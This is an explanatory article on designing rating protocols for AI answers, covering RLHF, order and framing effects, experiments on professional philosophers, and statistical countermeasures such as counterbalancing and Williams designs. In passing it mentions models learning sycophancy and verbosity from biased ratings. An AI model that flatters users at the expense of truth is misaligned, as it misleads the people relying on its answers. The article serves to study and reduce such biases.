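# Feedback protocols that counter order and framing effects in raters of AI answers

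## How AI answers are rated and what can tilt the ratings

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect ratings of their models' answers. They use the ratings to compare models and to train the next version to produce more of the kind of answers raters liked. A rater is a person who scores or compares AI answers, and an automated judge is a language model that does the same job. A feedback protocol is the set of rules for what the rater sees, in which order and wording, and what the rater has to record.

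The rules matter because a rating can change with an answer's position on the screen, the phrasing of the question or who the rater thinks wrote it, none of which has any bearing on how good the answer is.

### Scores, choices and rubrics

In the simplest format, the rater reads one answer and gives it a single score, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down. The rater has no other answer to compare it with. One person gives a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same person's standard may drift over an afternoon. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that judging an item in isolation puts a great burden on people to stay consistent.

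In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, so each answer serves as a baseline for the other. Some protocols also ask how much better it is. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 5-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an 8-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won.

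Raters generally find it easier to compare answers than to score them, but each comparison carries little information. It records which answer the rater chose but not why, so a model trained on many comparisons may learn to favor the wrong feature, such as length when raters chose the answers for their arguments. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

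With a rubric, the rater scores an answer separately on each criterion in a written list. For a philosophical answer, the list might include whether the premises are explicit, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether the answer deals with the most serious objection. The developer then combines the scores, often weighting some criteria more heavily.

### From ratings to a trained AI

Developers usually use ratings to train AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Meta's 2023 report on its language model Llama 2 describes the first two steps. Raters choose between two outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would approve of and can then make such choices automatically.

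The common way to build a reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer gets a number R, and the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

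In the third step, the AI answers further questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater needs to read these answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine candidate answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, according to the lecture slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise choices.) The reward model alone then scored answers to about 31,000 training prompts. If the contractors shared any habits of judgment, the reward model could apply them to every answer it scored.

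Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and raters pick the longer one 60 times out of 100. The formula then gives the longer answer a lead of about 0.4. The data contain nothing to show that this lead is a mistake, so training pushes the AI towards longer answers on every question, including questions no rater saw. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that can pass from the data to the finished model, along with formatting habits and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth.

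Some developers skip the reward model and train the AI directly on pairs of winning and losing answers, a method called direct preference optimization. This removes a step but leaves the raters' biases in the data. Replacing people with automated judges doesn't guarantee unbiased ratings either, since those judges can have biases of their own.

### What can go wrong in a rating

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused by the sequence or position in which items appear. For example, a teacher may give an average essay a lower grade right after marking a brilliant one than right after marking a poor one.

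A framing effect occurs when different wording of the same content changes a person's judgment. For example, people choose differently when a surgeon describes an operation by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite this example in *Position*, where they argue that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences.

A persuasive cue is a feature that raises approval without making the answer more correct. Correct spelling is a familiar example. *A Guide to Writing Philosophy Essays* warns students that their teacher will not grade spelling directly, but that it may still affect the grade through its psychological effect on the reader. The words "thus" and "therefore", which a language model can produce in any quantity, can be subtler cues in philosophical prose. In *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, the philosopher Pryor tells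 students not to throw them in to make their reasoning sound better argued than it is.

Ground truth is an independent standard for checking whether a rating is correct. For a forecast of rain on Tuesday, the ground truth is whether it rains that day.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose twenty people weigh the same suitcase, each on a different bathroom scale. Some scales read a little high and others a little low, so the average is close to the true weight. But if all the scales come from one faulty batch and read two kilograms too heavy, the average will be two kilograms too heavy as well, even with a thousand scales.

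Raters make random mistakes when they are tired, misread a sentence or click the wrong button. These mistakes favor one answer as often as the other, so their effect on the average shrinks as the number of raters grows. A bias that raters share pushes ratings in one direction, so averaging does not remove it, and taking a majority vote can make it worse. Suppose a persuasive cue gives each rater a 60% chance of preferring the worse of two answers. If the raters judge independently, a majority of nine will pick the worse answer about 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time.

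Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right, because a shared bias can also make them agree. Developers commonly remove or down-weight questions on which raters disagree. That may reduce random error, but it does not correct a shared bias.

Ghafouri and colleagues name three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random and averaging works: raters understand the criteria in the same way, they hold stable views, and the rating procedure does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet these conditions. Unfamiliar questions about values often don't, because people form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also disagree because they hold different values, which is not an error, and averaging their ratings then gives a compromise rather than an estimate of the truth.

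### A running example: the extra happy person

Suppose an AI has produced two answers to the question "Is it better, other things equal, to create an extra happy person?" Here "other things equal" means that the new person takes nothing from anyone and the parents end up neither better nor worse off. Answer A is yes, on the grounds that a happy life contains good things and a world with more good in it is better. Answer B is no, on the grounds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and a person who never exists is not there to miss anything. Both positions have defenders in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices about who and how many will exist, and the field has reached no consensus. The question can also be worded as "Is it *bad to fail* to create that person?", and Answer A is again yes and Answer B no.

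Either of the same two answers could win, depending on their order, the wording, the labels and the rater's own views. A rater with no settled view might find the two arguments about equally strong. If that rater reads Answer A first, its picture of a happy life may shape how they judge both answers, and Answer B can look like a quibble. If Answer B comes first, the rater already has the absent person in mind, and Answer A seems to have overlooked the problem. The second wording could help Answer B in either order, since "fail to create" may call up a childless couple whom someone is accusing of a wrong. A label that credits Answer A to a professor of ethics and Answer B to a chatbot could give Answer A more authority than its argument warrants. A rater who does have a view, perhaps after years of thinking about whether to have children, may look for flaws in the unwelcome answer and read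 the other one generously.

The two wordings are not perfectly equivalent, however. A person can consistently believe that creating someone would be better and that not creating them would not be bad, just as giving to charity can be good without it being wrong not to give. A rater whose judgment changes with the wording may be making a mistake or may be drawing this distinction.

Questions of this kind are especially hard for any feedback protocol. In mathematics a developer can often check automatically which of two answers is correct and label the pair accordingly, but no such check exists for the question about the extra happy person. A proof would only move the dispute to its premises. An experiment would not settle it either. If someone created the person and the life turned out happy, a defender of Answer B would accept that and still deny that creating the person had made the world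 better. The essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* raises the possibility that philosophy, and above all ethics, is especially difficult to evaluate even compared with other conceptual research. It also says the answers may be partly specific to humans, in which case ground truth in the ordinary sense might not exist. Hiring specialists would not solve the problem, because expertise does not remove order and framing effects.

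We can detect a rater's inconsistency without an answer key. If a rater prefers Answer A in one order and Answer B in the other, with nothing else changed, the two choices cannot both reflect a stable judgment of the texts, though we still don't know which choice is better.

### Five countermeasures and their price

Lambert puts a smaller contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, so a measure that doubles the number of ratings is a serious expense. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that checking everything would be costly, but argue that repeating even a small set of items can show something about data quality.

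*Counterbalanced presentation* is meant to reduce order effects. Half the raters see Answer A first and half see Answer B first, so any advantage from position is shared between the two answers. Splitting the raters requires no extra ratings, but having every rater judge both orders doubles the number. With three answers, there are six possible orders to balance.

To counter framing effects, a developer can collect ratings under several wordings of the question and check whether the same answer wins each time. If every rater judges every version, using two wordings doubles the work, and also showing the answers in both orders quadruples it. Someone also has to decide whether the wordings mean the same thing.

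*Blinding* means hiding information from the rater that should not affect the rating, such as the author's name. Hiding a name is easy and needs no additional ratings. Persuasive cues such as length and style are harder to hide, because an editor has to make the two answers similar without damaging either argument. A developer who wants to know how much the name affected the ratings must also collect a second set with the name showing.

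*Rubrics that score reasoning apart from conclusions* are meant to limit the influence of the rater's own opinion. A rater who disagrees with Answer A's "yes" can still record that it follows from the premises. This is an old idea in teaching. Millgram (2024), in *Writing Your Philosophy Paper*, tells students that they "will be graded on the argument". Rating a pair of answers on five criteria takes ten scores, while a pairwise choice takes one click.

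*Calibration on known-answer tasks* checks the raters themselves. The developer includes items whose correct rating is already known but hidden from the rater, then retrains raters who do badly on them or gives their ratings less weight. If one item in ten is a known-answer item, a tenth of the ratings add no information about the AI's answers. Nobody can write such an item for the question about the extra happy person, so the known answers have to come from related tasks, such as spotting an invalid step in an argument. A rater could be excellent at those tasks and still favor whichever answer came first.

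## Experiments on professional philosophers

Developers would have less need for special protocols if better or more careful raters were immune to order and framing effects. For philosophical questions, professional philosophers are the natural choice. They have years of practice spotting ambiguous phrases and telling which details of an example matter, and developers could also ask them to take their time.

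Philosophers have argued about this immunity because they often test a moral theory by imagining a case and asking whether the theory gives the verdict that seems right. When researchers found that ordinary people's verdicts change with the order of the cases, some philosophers replied that only trained judgment counts. This reply is called the expertise defense. In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini relays the comparison behind it, that nobody distrusts mathematicians just because ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series.

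### The 2012 study

The philosopher Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Cushman (2012) tested the defense in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by comparing professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside academia. All three groups rated actions in imaginary scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad, and the order of the scenarios varied from person to person.

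The best-known scenarios come from the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy person into the boxcar's path. Schwitzgebel (2011) reported how many people gave the two actions the same rating:

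| Group | Switch shown first | Push shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The shift is slightly larger for philosophers than for the others, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Scenarios about moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl) and about acts and omissions (snatching a drowning person's life vest, or failing to offer one) gave similar results.

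Order mostly affects judgments of the Switch case. People who have just condemned pushing tend to condemn flipping the switch as well. People who see Switch first often accept flipping the switch, but still don't accept pushing. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that, in general, order changes the judgment of an action only when people normally accept that action and one they reject comes immediately before it. Their experiment largely confirmed this. If the pattern carries over to ratings of AI answers, a defensible answer could lose points because it came after one that the rater found repugnant.

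After the scenarios, participants answered a question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, a general principle that it is worse to use a person's death as a means to a good end than to cause the death as a side effect. The doctrine gives a reason to judge Push worse than Switch. In Schwitzgebel (2012), *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"*, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters also reversed the moral luck cases, so that the order of both pairs influenced answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among PhDs with competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

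Case order had no such effect on non-philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not see what the principle had to do with the boxcars. The philosophers did, and some apparently chose the principle that fitted the verdicts they had just given. If so, asking expert raters to justify their ratings in writing would not protect against order effects, since the order could affect the justifications too. But this turned out to be the least secure of the 2012 findings.

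### The 2015 study

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions that would shrink the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them with PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Each person rated the Switch case and one other trolley case, in random order. The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path, without ever touching the victim.

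Participants then read two disaster problems modeled on a famous one by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. The safe program will save 200 people. The risky program has a one-quarter chance of saving all 800 and a three-quarters chance of saving nobody. Either program saves 200 people on average. A second version described the same programs by how many people would die. Each participant saw one wording for the disease problem and the other for a similar problem about a nuclear meltdown.

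The experimenters also instructed half of the participants to reflect. They made these participants wait 15 seconds before each answer and asked them to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the scenario and "different ways of describing the case".

Order again affected the ratings. On a seven-point scale where higher means worse and 4 means "neither good nor bad", philosophers and non-philosophers together gave the Switch case an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. On average, then, flipping the switch went from mildly good to mildly bad. The averages for Push and Drop changed less, from 5.5 to 5.2 for Push and from 4.8 to 4.3 for Drop. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first.

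The wording of the disaster problems had a larger effect. On their first disaster problem, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when the description gave the number of deaths, and 32% did when it gave the number of people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap of 47 points was not significantly different from the other academics' gap of 40, so there is no sign that philosophers were more resistant. The study was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting even a fairly small difference between the two groups.

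The instructions to reflect did not reduce either effect, although people plainly followed them. The median time on the first trolley case rose from 49 to 98 seconds. Reflection also led more people to distinguish between their two trolley cases. In this condition, 39% rated both cases the same, compared with 54% of the others.

Order effects were also no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the 40% who said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, or the 20% who claimed expertise. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the remaining philosophers. The ethicists' larger shift may be chance, and the comparisons between subgroups had less statistical power than the comparison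 between philosophers and non-philosophers.

The 2015 study did not replicate the effect of case order on endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time when Switch came first and 62% of the time when it came second, a difference well within chance and in the opposite direction from 2012. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the questionnaire, unlike the earlier one, included the disaster problems, left out the moral luck cases, and came with instructions to reflect for half of the participants. Only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research had answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison. The study did find some evidence that cases can influence principles in another way. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% called it morally better to do harm in a personal, face-to-face way, against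 22% of those who had seen Push. The two studies give solid evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, and mixed evidence that it changes the principles they endorse.

### Do the two wordings mean the same?

The psychologist Mandel has objected that the disaster problem may not test irrationality. People might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". On that reading, the safe program can save more people than stated in the first version, and more people than stated can die under it in the second. It then makes sense to choose the safe program when the description counts people saved and to gamble when it counts deaths.

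Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that if the words themselves carried the extra meaning, they should have had the same effect in the second problem as in the first. But choices in the second problem were closer to an even split under both wordings. The two also argue that experts on framing effects presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, so these experts should have shown smaller framing effects.

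The first answer is suggestive but not conclusive, because people who have just answered a similar problem may want to be consistent, which could hide an effect of meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that there may be other ways to interpret the results as rational. Adding the word "exactly" to both versions would easily rule out this particular reading. The two wordings of the question about the extra happy person are harder to fix, because philosophers could dispute whether they differ in meaning.

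### Learning, familiarity and stable opinions

The philosophers Horne and Livengood pointed out that people who answer after each scenario may have learned something from the earlier one, which would make a changed verdict reasonable. Schwitzgebel (2015) doubts that a brief questionnaire taught ethics professors anything new about such familiar cases. The objection also doesn't apply to the framing effect in the first disaster problem, because no other disaster problem came before it. It applies more strongly to raters who score AI answers one at a time. They may well learn from Answer A about an aspect of the question that Answer B ignores, and be right to give Answer B a lower score. In a pairwise comparison, raters who read both answers before choosing have the same information whichever answer they read first.

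Another reason Rini found the 2012 results puzzling is that most ethicists have taught the trolley problem many times. They could remember their usual answer, and the order of the questions should not change what they remember. The shifts may have come from people who were inattentive, who had never formed an opinion, or who knew that their opinion was unstable and would never have built a theory on it. In a survey of professional philosophers that Rini cites, only 47.9% flatly accepted or flatly rejected switching the trolley. The others chose options such as "leaning toward" an answer, or said that there was no fact of the matter. The order experiments did not let participants answer that they had no settled view.

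This argument has some merit as a defense of philosophy, because an answer that someone gives only when forced to is not a considered judgment. It is less reassuring for AI developers, who commonly force raters to choose and then train on their answers.

The 2015 questions about familiarity and stability were partly a response to an early version of Rini's critique. Schwitzgebel concludes from the answers that philosophers mostly cannot tell whether their opinions are stable. Rini replied that professionals may be reluctant to call their opinions unstable unless the question makes clear that there is no shame in it. Rini also cites contrary evidence from an experiment by the psychologist Wright, in which order had less effect on non-philosophers' more confident judgments. It is therefore unclear whether a developer could filter out order effects by asking raters how sure they are. Rini proposes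 questioning the same philosophers on two occasions to see whether their answers change, which would not depend on self-knowledge.

### How many people change their minds

A majority of philosophers may have been unaffected, so these results don't show that philosophers in general are easily swayed. Rini points out that the largest shift in the 2012 study, on the Doctrine of the Double Effect, amounts to 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman agree that their data allow for an unaffected majority.

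However, 42% is the difference between two separate groups' endorsement rates (70% and 28%), so it estimates the minimum share of people who would have answered differently. It is a minimum because anyone who shifts in the less common direction cancels out someone who shifts in the more common one. The same subtraction for the disaster problem suggests that at least 47% of philosophers would have made the other choice under the other wording.

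Schwitzgebel gives two reasons why a stable majority would be only partly reassuring. First, these experiments varied one or two factors, and a person who resists those may be swayed by others, such as mood or the company they are in. Second, small risks add up over a chain of reasoning. For example, if a conclusion rests on five judgments, each with an independent 20% chance of being unstable, all five will be stable only about a third of the time. Rini adds that philosophers cannot tell by introspection whether they belong to the affected group.

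The size of the shift matters most to a developer, because a shift of 19 points, like the one among philosophers in the 2012 trolley cases, could turn a 55% majority for one answer into a 36% minority.

### Later tests of expertise

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a broader experiment in which moral philosophers and laypeople read five scenarios, each designed to test for a different bias. In one, a man on a pier could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, knowing the shark would then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that he should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others read the same sentence, but ending with the fisherman being killed.

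The choice of ending significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. Philosophers were significantly affected in the Tversky and Kahneman problem, the best-known of the five. Across all five scenarios, the wording affected both groups, and the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, though not significantly so. In reply to a reader's question, Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that correcting for the number of comparisons would make the result for the shark scenario non-significant, but said they would bet on a successful replication. They also stress that nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases philosophers would resist. A developer would have to test expert raters on each bias separately.

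Some reported biases are in doubt. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found in 2013 that philosophers judged an action differently when they imagined themselves, rather than someone else, doing it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, also doubts a finding that the smell of disinfectant changes philosophers' moral judgments, because experiments of that type have generally failed to replicate. The order effects on trolley cases are better supported, since the 2015 study reproduced them with a new sample.

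Horvath's review also covers a 2019 study by Löhr that has the advantage of tracking individuals. Löhr asked people about several versions of the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user a blissful but simulated life. Philosophers were somewhat more consistent than laypeople, but 29% of the philosophers contradicted themselves from one version to another.

Research on other kinds of experts has had similar results. A 1998 meta-analysis by Kühberger found no significant difference between groups of participants in the size of framing effects, and Reyna and colleagues found in 2014 that intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects than college students. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite both studies. They also cite evidence that philosophers do better than other people on math problems that invite a wrong intuitive answer, and that philosophy graduate students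 are better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Philosophers may therefore still be the best people to judge whether an AI's argument is valid, even if they are no less sensitive than others to the order in which they read two arguments.

Horvath concludes that expertise in judging imaginary cases is "largely a myth", and suggests that philosophers lack it because they get too little feedback. Chess players become masters by judging thousands of positions and finding out promptly and reliably whether they were right. They become so skilled that an average club player beats an international master in well under 1% of games. Philosophy students get nothing like this feedback on their judgments of cases. A study discussed in Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* found that students' judgments changed only within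 particular areas of philosophy, with no sign of a general skill.

### Applying this to ratings of AI answers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that future attempts to reduce bias should look beyond training people in logic and asking them to reflect. They mention changing how choices are presented, which counterbalancing and varied wordings do, and training people with feedback, which requires tasks with known answers.

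By their figures, the instructions to reflect doubled the time people spent on the trolley cases without reducing the order effect. For about the same money, a developer could pay for a second rating with the order reversed, which would at least reveal the effect. The second rating should preferably come from someone else, because people's answers to a second wording may depend on their answers to the first.

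Warning raters about order effects is another easy option, but nobody knows whether it works. When a reader proposed testing it on philosophers, Schwitzgebel thought a warning would plausibly help but could also backfire by making people more anxious to be consistent with their first answer, which may partly cause the effect.

All of these experiments asked people to judge imaginary actions, not AI answers, which contain arguments that a rater can reread and check. Even the people who reflected typically spent less than two minutes on a case. An expert who works on two essays for an hour might be less affected. But the order of cases within an answer can also affect a rater. An answer that discusses pushing before switching may lead the reader to condemn both, and swapping the positions of the two answers on the screen would not change that.

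## What averaging over orders and wordings can cancel

Experience and reflection did not protect the philosophers from order effects, but counterbalancing may cancel an order effect when ratings are averaged, even if individual raters remain susceptible to it.

### The additive model

Suppose raters compare the two answers about the extra happy person. When Answer A comes first, 70% choose it, and when it comes second, 50% do. Those results are 20 points and 0 points above an even split.

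The simplest model has two parts. The raters' preference for Answer A over Answer B, whatever the order, is d, and the advantage of coming first is b. Answer A gains b when it comes first and loses b when Answer B does:

A first: d + b = 20

A second: d − b = 0

Adding the two lines cancels b, so d is half the sum, or 10 points. Half the difference between the lines gives b, which is also 10 points, because subtracting cancels d. Under the model, support for Answer A is 60% once the effect of position is removed. A developer who had shown only one order would have reported 70% or 50%, depending on the order.

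Medical researchers use the same arithmetic in crossover trials, where half the patients take treatment A and then treatment B, and the other half take them in the reverse order. In an example from *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015), treatment A beats treatment B by 9.6 points in one group and 7.8 in the other. The estimated treatment effect is therefore 8.7, and b is 0.9.

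Averaging over both orders works better on graded scores than on bare choices. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, re-examined a small network that predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The network was right 94.9% of the time when the preferred reply always came first, and 19.2% of the time after Kirin swapped the replies. Those figures average about 57%. But when Kirin averaged the network's scores for each pair over both orders before picking a winner, it was right 64.7% of the time. Graded scores can also help with human raters. A rater who calls Answer A "much better" when A comes first and Answer B "slightly better" when B comes first has favored A overall. If the developer records only the winners, the two judgments look like a draw.

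### What stays in the preference

The quantity d includes the effect of everything that stays with an answer when the order changes. Suppose Answer A gets 2 points for its argument and 8 for its greater length. Then d is 10, the same as if all 10 points were for its argument. The effects of an author's name, a confident tone and the rater's prior liking for the conclusion also stay in d.

### When position is very strong

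No answer can win more than 100% of the time, so the additive model cannot hold for percentages when position has a large effect. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds quality and position on the Bradley–Terry scale. Suppose Answer A leads by 1 on that scale, so a rater with no position preference would choose it 73% of the time. A rater who picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time would choose Answer A 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, or about 60% on average.

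Averaging gives the right winner here but shrinks its lead. Liu and colleagues show that, for answers of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the lead by about 1 − D², where D is the share of choices for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second when both are equally good. In this case D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves 36% of the lead. With the milder order effect in the running example, the lead shrinks by less than 5%.

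A developer can avoid the shrinkage by recording which answer came first and estimating the effect of position as a separate term. When Liu and colleagues did this for automated judges on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4 replaced claude-v1 at the top of the ranking, which matched the human votes.

### Order effects that differ between answers

The model assumes that both answers gain equally from coming first. Data from a single pair cannot test this, because some d and b will fit any two percentages. Suppose Answer A gains 16 points from coming first, because its picture of a happy life affects how raters read Answer B, while Answer B gains only 4. If raters would prefer A by 4 points without order effects, the results will be 4 + 16 = 20 with A first and 4 − 4 = 0 with B first, the same as before. The average is still 10 points, but 6 of them come from the order effect. In general,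 averaging leaves an error of half the difference between the two advantages.

Order often affects one case more than the other. The trolley experiments moved ratings of the Switch case much more than ratings of Push, and Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, found the same asymmetry when volunteers judged pairs of legal cases. In one pair, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a crewmate. The crew drew lots in one case, and in the other the two senior men simply killed the apprentice. Volunteers rated how reasonable the sailors' legal defense was on a scale from 0 to 100. When the apprentice case came second rather than first, its rating fell from 51.5 to 36.2. The rating for drawing lots fell from 69.3 to 64.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two cases was 18 points using first responses alone and 23 points when averaged over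 both orders. In another pair, about a patient who wished to die and donate organs, the case more affected by order moved towards the other one, so averaging made the gap smaller.

The first responses are not necessarily the correct ones, since people may have learned something relevant from the earlier case.

The advantage of coming first also varies between the AI systems that produce the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used automated judges to compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second, but the standard deviation across systems was 7.3 points and the largest advantage was 25 points. A developer therefore can't estimate b once and subtract it everywhere, but needs to have each pair judged in both orders.

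### Carry-over and its remedies

Carry-over, where one judgment affects the next, is a particular problem when raters score answers one at a time or judge the same pair twice. A principle a person used to judge one moral case may shape how they judge the next, which *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* calls the transfer effect. Averaging over both orders cancels carry-over only if each answer affects the judgment of the other equally.

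Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*, simulated a treatment that improves a score by 2 points and leaves 1 point of benefit behind. Patients who took the treatment first still had that point during the control period, so the treatment appeared to help them by only 1 point. The other half showed the full 2 points, and the average came out at 1.5. Adding a term for carry-over to the statistical model brought the estimate back to 2.0. However, it also tripled the variance, from 0.42 to 1.27, so a trial would need about three times as many patients for the same precision. (The penalty was smaller in simulations with other patterns of correlation between measurements.)

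A developer can also *use only the first score* that each rater gives. No other answer has influenced that score, but this method discards half the scores and compares answers scored by different people, some stricter than others. Li and colleagues note that a crossover trial can match the precision of an ordinary trial with half the participants or fewer, because it compares each person with themselves. They also warn against testing for carry-over and keeping only the first period if the test finds any. This procedure gives biased estimates, so the developer should decide before seeing the data whether to use only first scores.

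For pairwise comparisons, the developer can *show each order to different raters*. Nobody then repeats an earlier choice to be consistent. But the developer can't see which raters would have chosen differently in the other order, and the estimate is imprecise unless there are many raters. With ten raters for each order, the 60% in the running example has a margin of error of about 21 points at the 95% confidence level. Narrowing that to 10 points takes about 46 raters for each order.

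A break between sessions is the standard remedy in drug trials, where researchers can base its length on how quickly the body clears the drug, as *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains. In a tasting study of three grape juices, *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, participants used water and unsalted crackers to clear their palates. But the effect of an argument may never wear off. Li and colleagues call crossover designs inappropriate for treatments such as vaccines, which can change a person permanently, and a rater who reads the point about the absent person in Answer B may remember it a month later. Some raters will also fail to come back, so their first judgments can't be compared with later ones.

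### More answers and more wordings

Two answers can be shown in two orders, four in 24 and six in 720. A Latin square is a smaller set of orders in which every item appears once in every position. In the simplest kind, each order shifts the previous one by one place, as in ABC, BCA, CAB. *A multi-mechanism partial counterbalancing approach for multi-session esports performance research* used this kind of square for six categories of video game settings.

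Such a square balances positions but not neighbors. In the six-row version, the first category comes immediately before the second in five rows out of six, so any carry-over between them remains. A Williams design fixes this. Here is one for four answers:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

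In a Williams design, every answer appears once in each position and comes immediately after every other answer exactly once. With three answers, balancing which answer follows which takes all six orders. The design can make recruitment awkward. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, an experiment in which people rated sentences, combined a Williams design with other kinds of balance and needed participants in multiples of 24.

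A Williams design may offer only a small benefit over random orders. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) showed carry-over in automated judges. One judge accepted 73.0% of research proposals that came after a rejection, but 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance. They also simulated choosing the best of six items. A Williams design raised the chance of a correct choice by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points when the simulation imitated a judge with a strong position effect, but made no detectable difference with another judge. The gain also shrinks as the number of items grows.

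A balanced design can also leave some order effects in place. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that moves each option through every position and averages the results on a logarithmic scale. This cancels the effect of position exactly if the effects of position and content add together on that scale. But rotation does not balance which options are next to each other, and reversing the options still changed 14% of the system's answers on one test set and 18% on another.

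Wordings can be crossed with orders in the same way: the developer collects ratings for every combination. With invented figures for the share choosing Answer A, the running example might look like this:

| Question | A first | A second |
|---|---|---|
| Is it better to create the person? | 70% | 50% |
| Is it bad to fail to create the person? | 58% | 38% |

The average is 54%. Order moves it by 10 points either way and wording by 6. Having four figures rather than two also makes it possible to check whether the effects of order and wording simply add up. If they do, the gap between the orders should be the same in both rows, and it is 20 points in each. If the second row had been 50% and 46%, no single value of b would describe both wordings.

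With 46 raters for each combination of order and wording, this one pair needs 184 raters, compared with 92 for a single wording. If 46 people each judged all four versions, there would still be 184 ratings, but three-quarters of them would come after an earlier judgment of the same pair. When raters score four answers one at a time, a Williams design with two wordings has eight versions. Ten raters per version would give 320 scores. Using all 24 orders, with the same two wordings and ten raters per version, would take 1,920.

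### Why a hundred raters may be hardly better than ten

Statisticians often measure the quality of an estimate by its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value. For n raters whose individual errors are independent,

mean squared error = (shared bias)² + variance / n.

Suppose raters score an answer from 0 to 100. They share a bias of 10 points, and their scores have a standard deviation of 15, or a variance of 225. With ten raters, the mean squared error of their average score is 100 + 22.5 = 122.5, so the typical error (its square root) is 11.1 points. With a hundred raters, the mean squared error is 100 + 2.25 = 102.25 and the typical error is 10.1 points, an improvement of only one point. Halving the bias with the original ten raters would reduce the typical error to 6.9 points.

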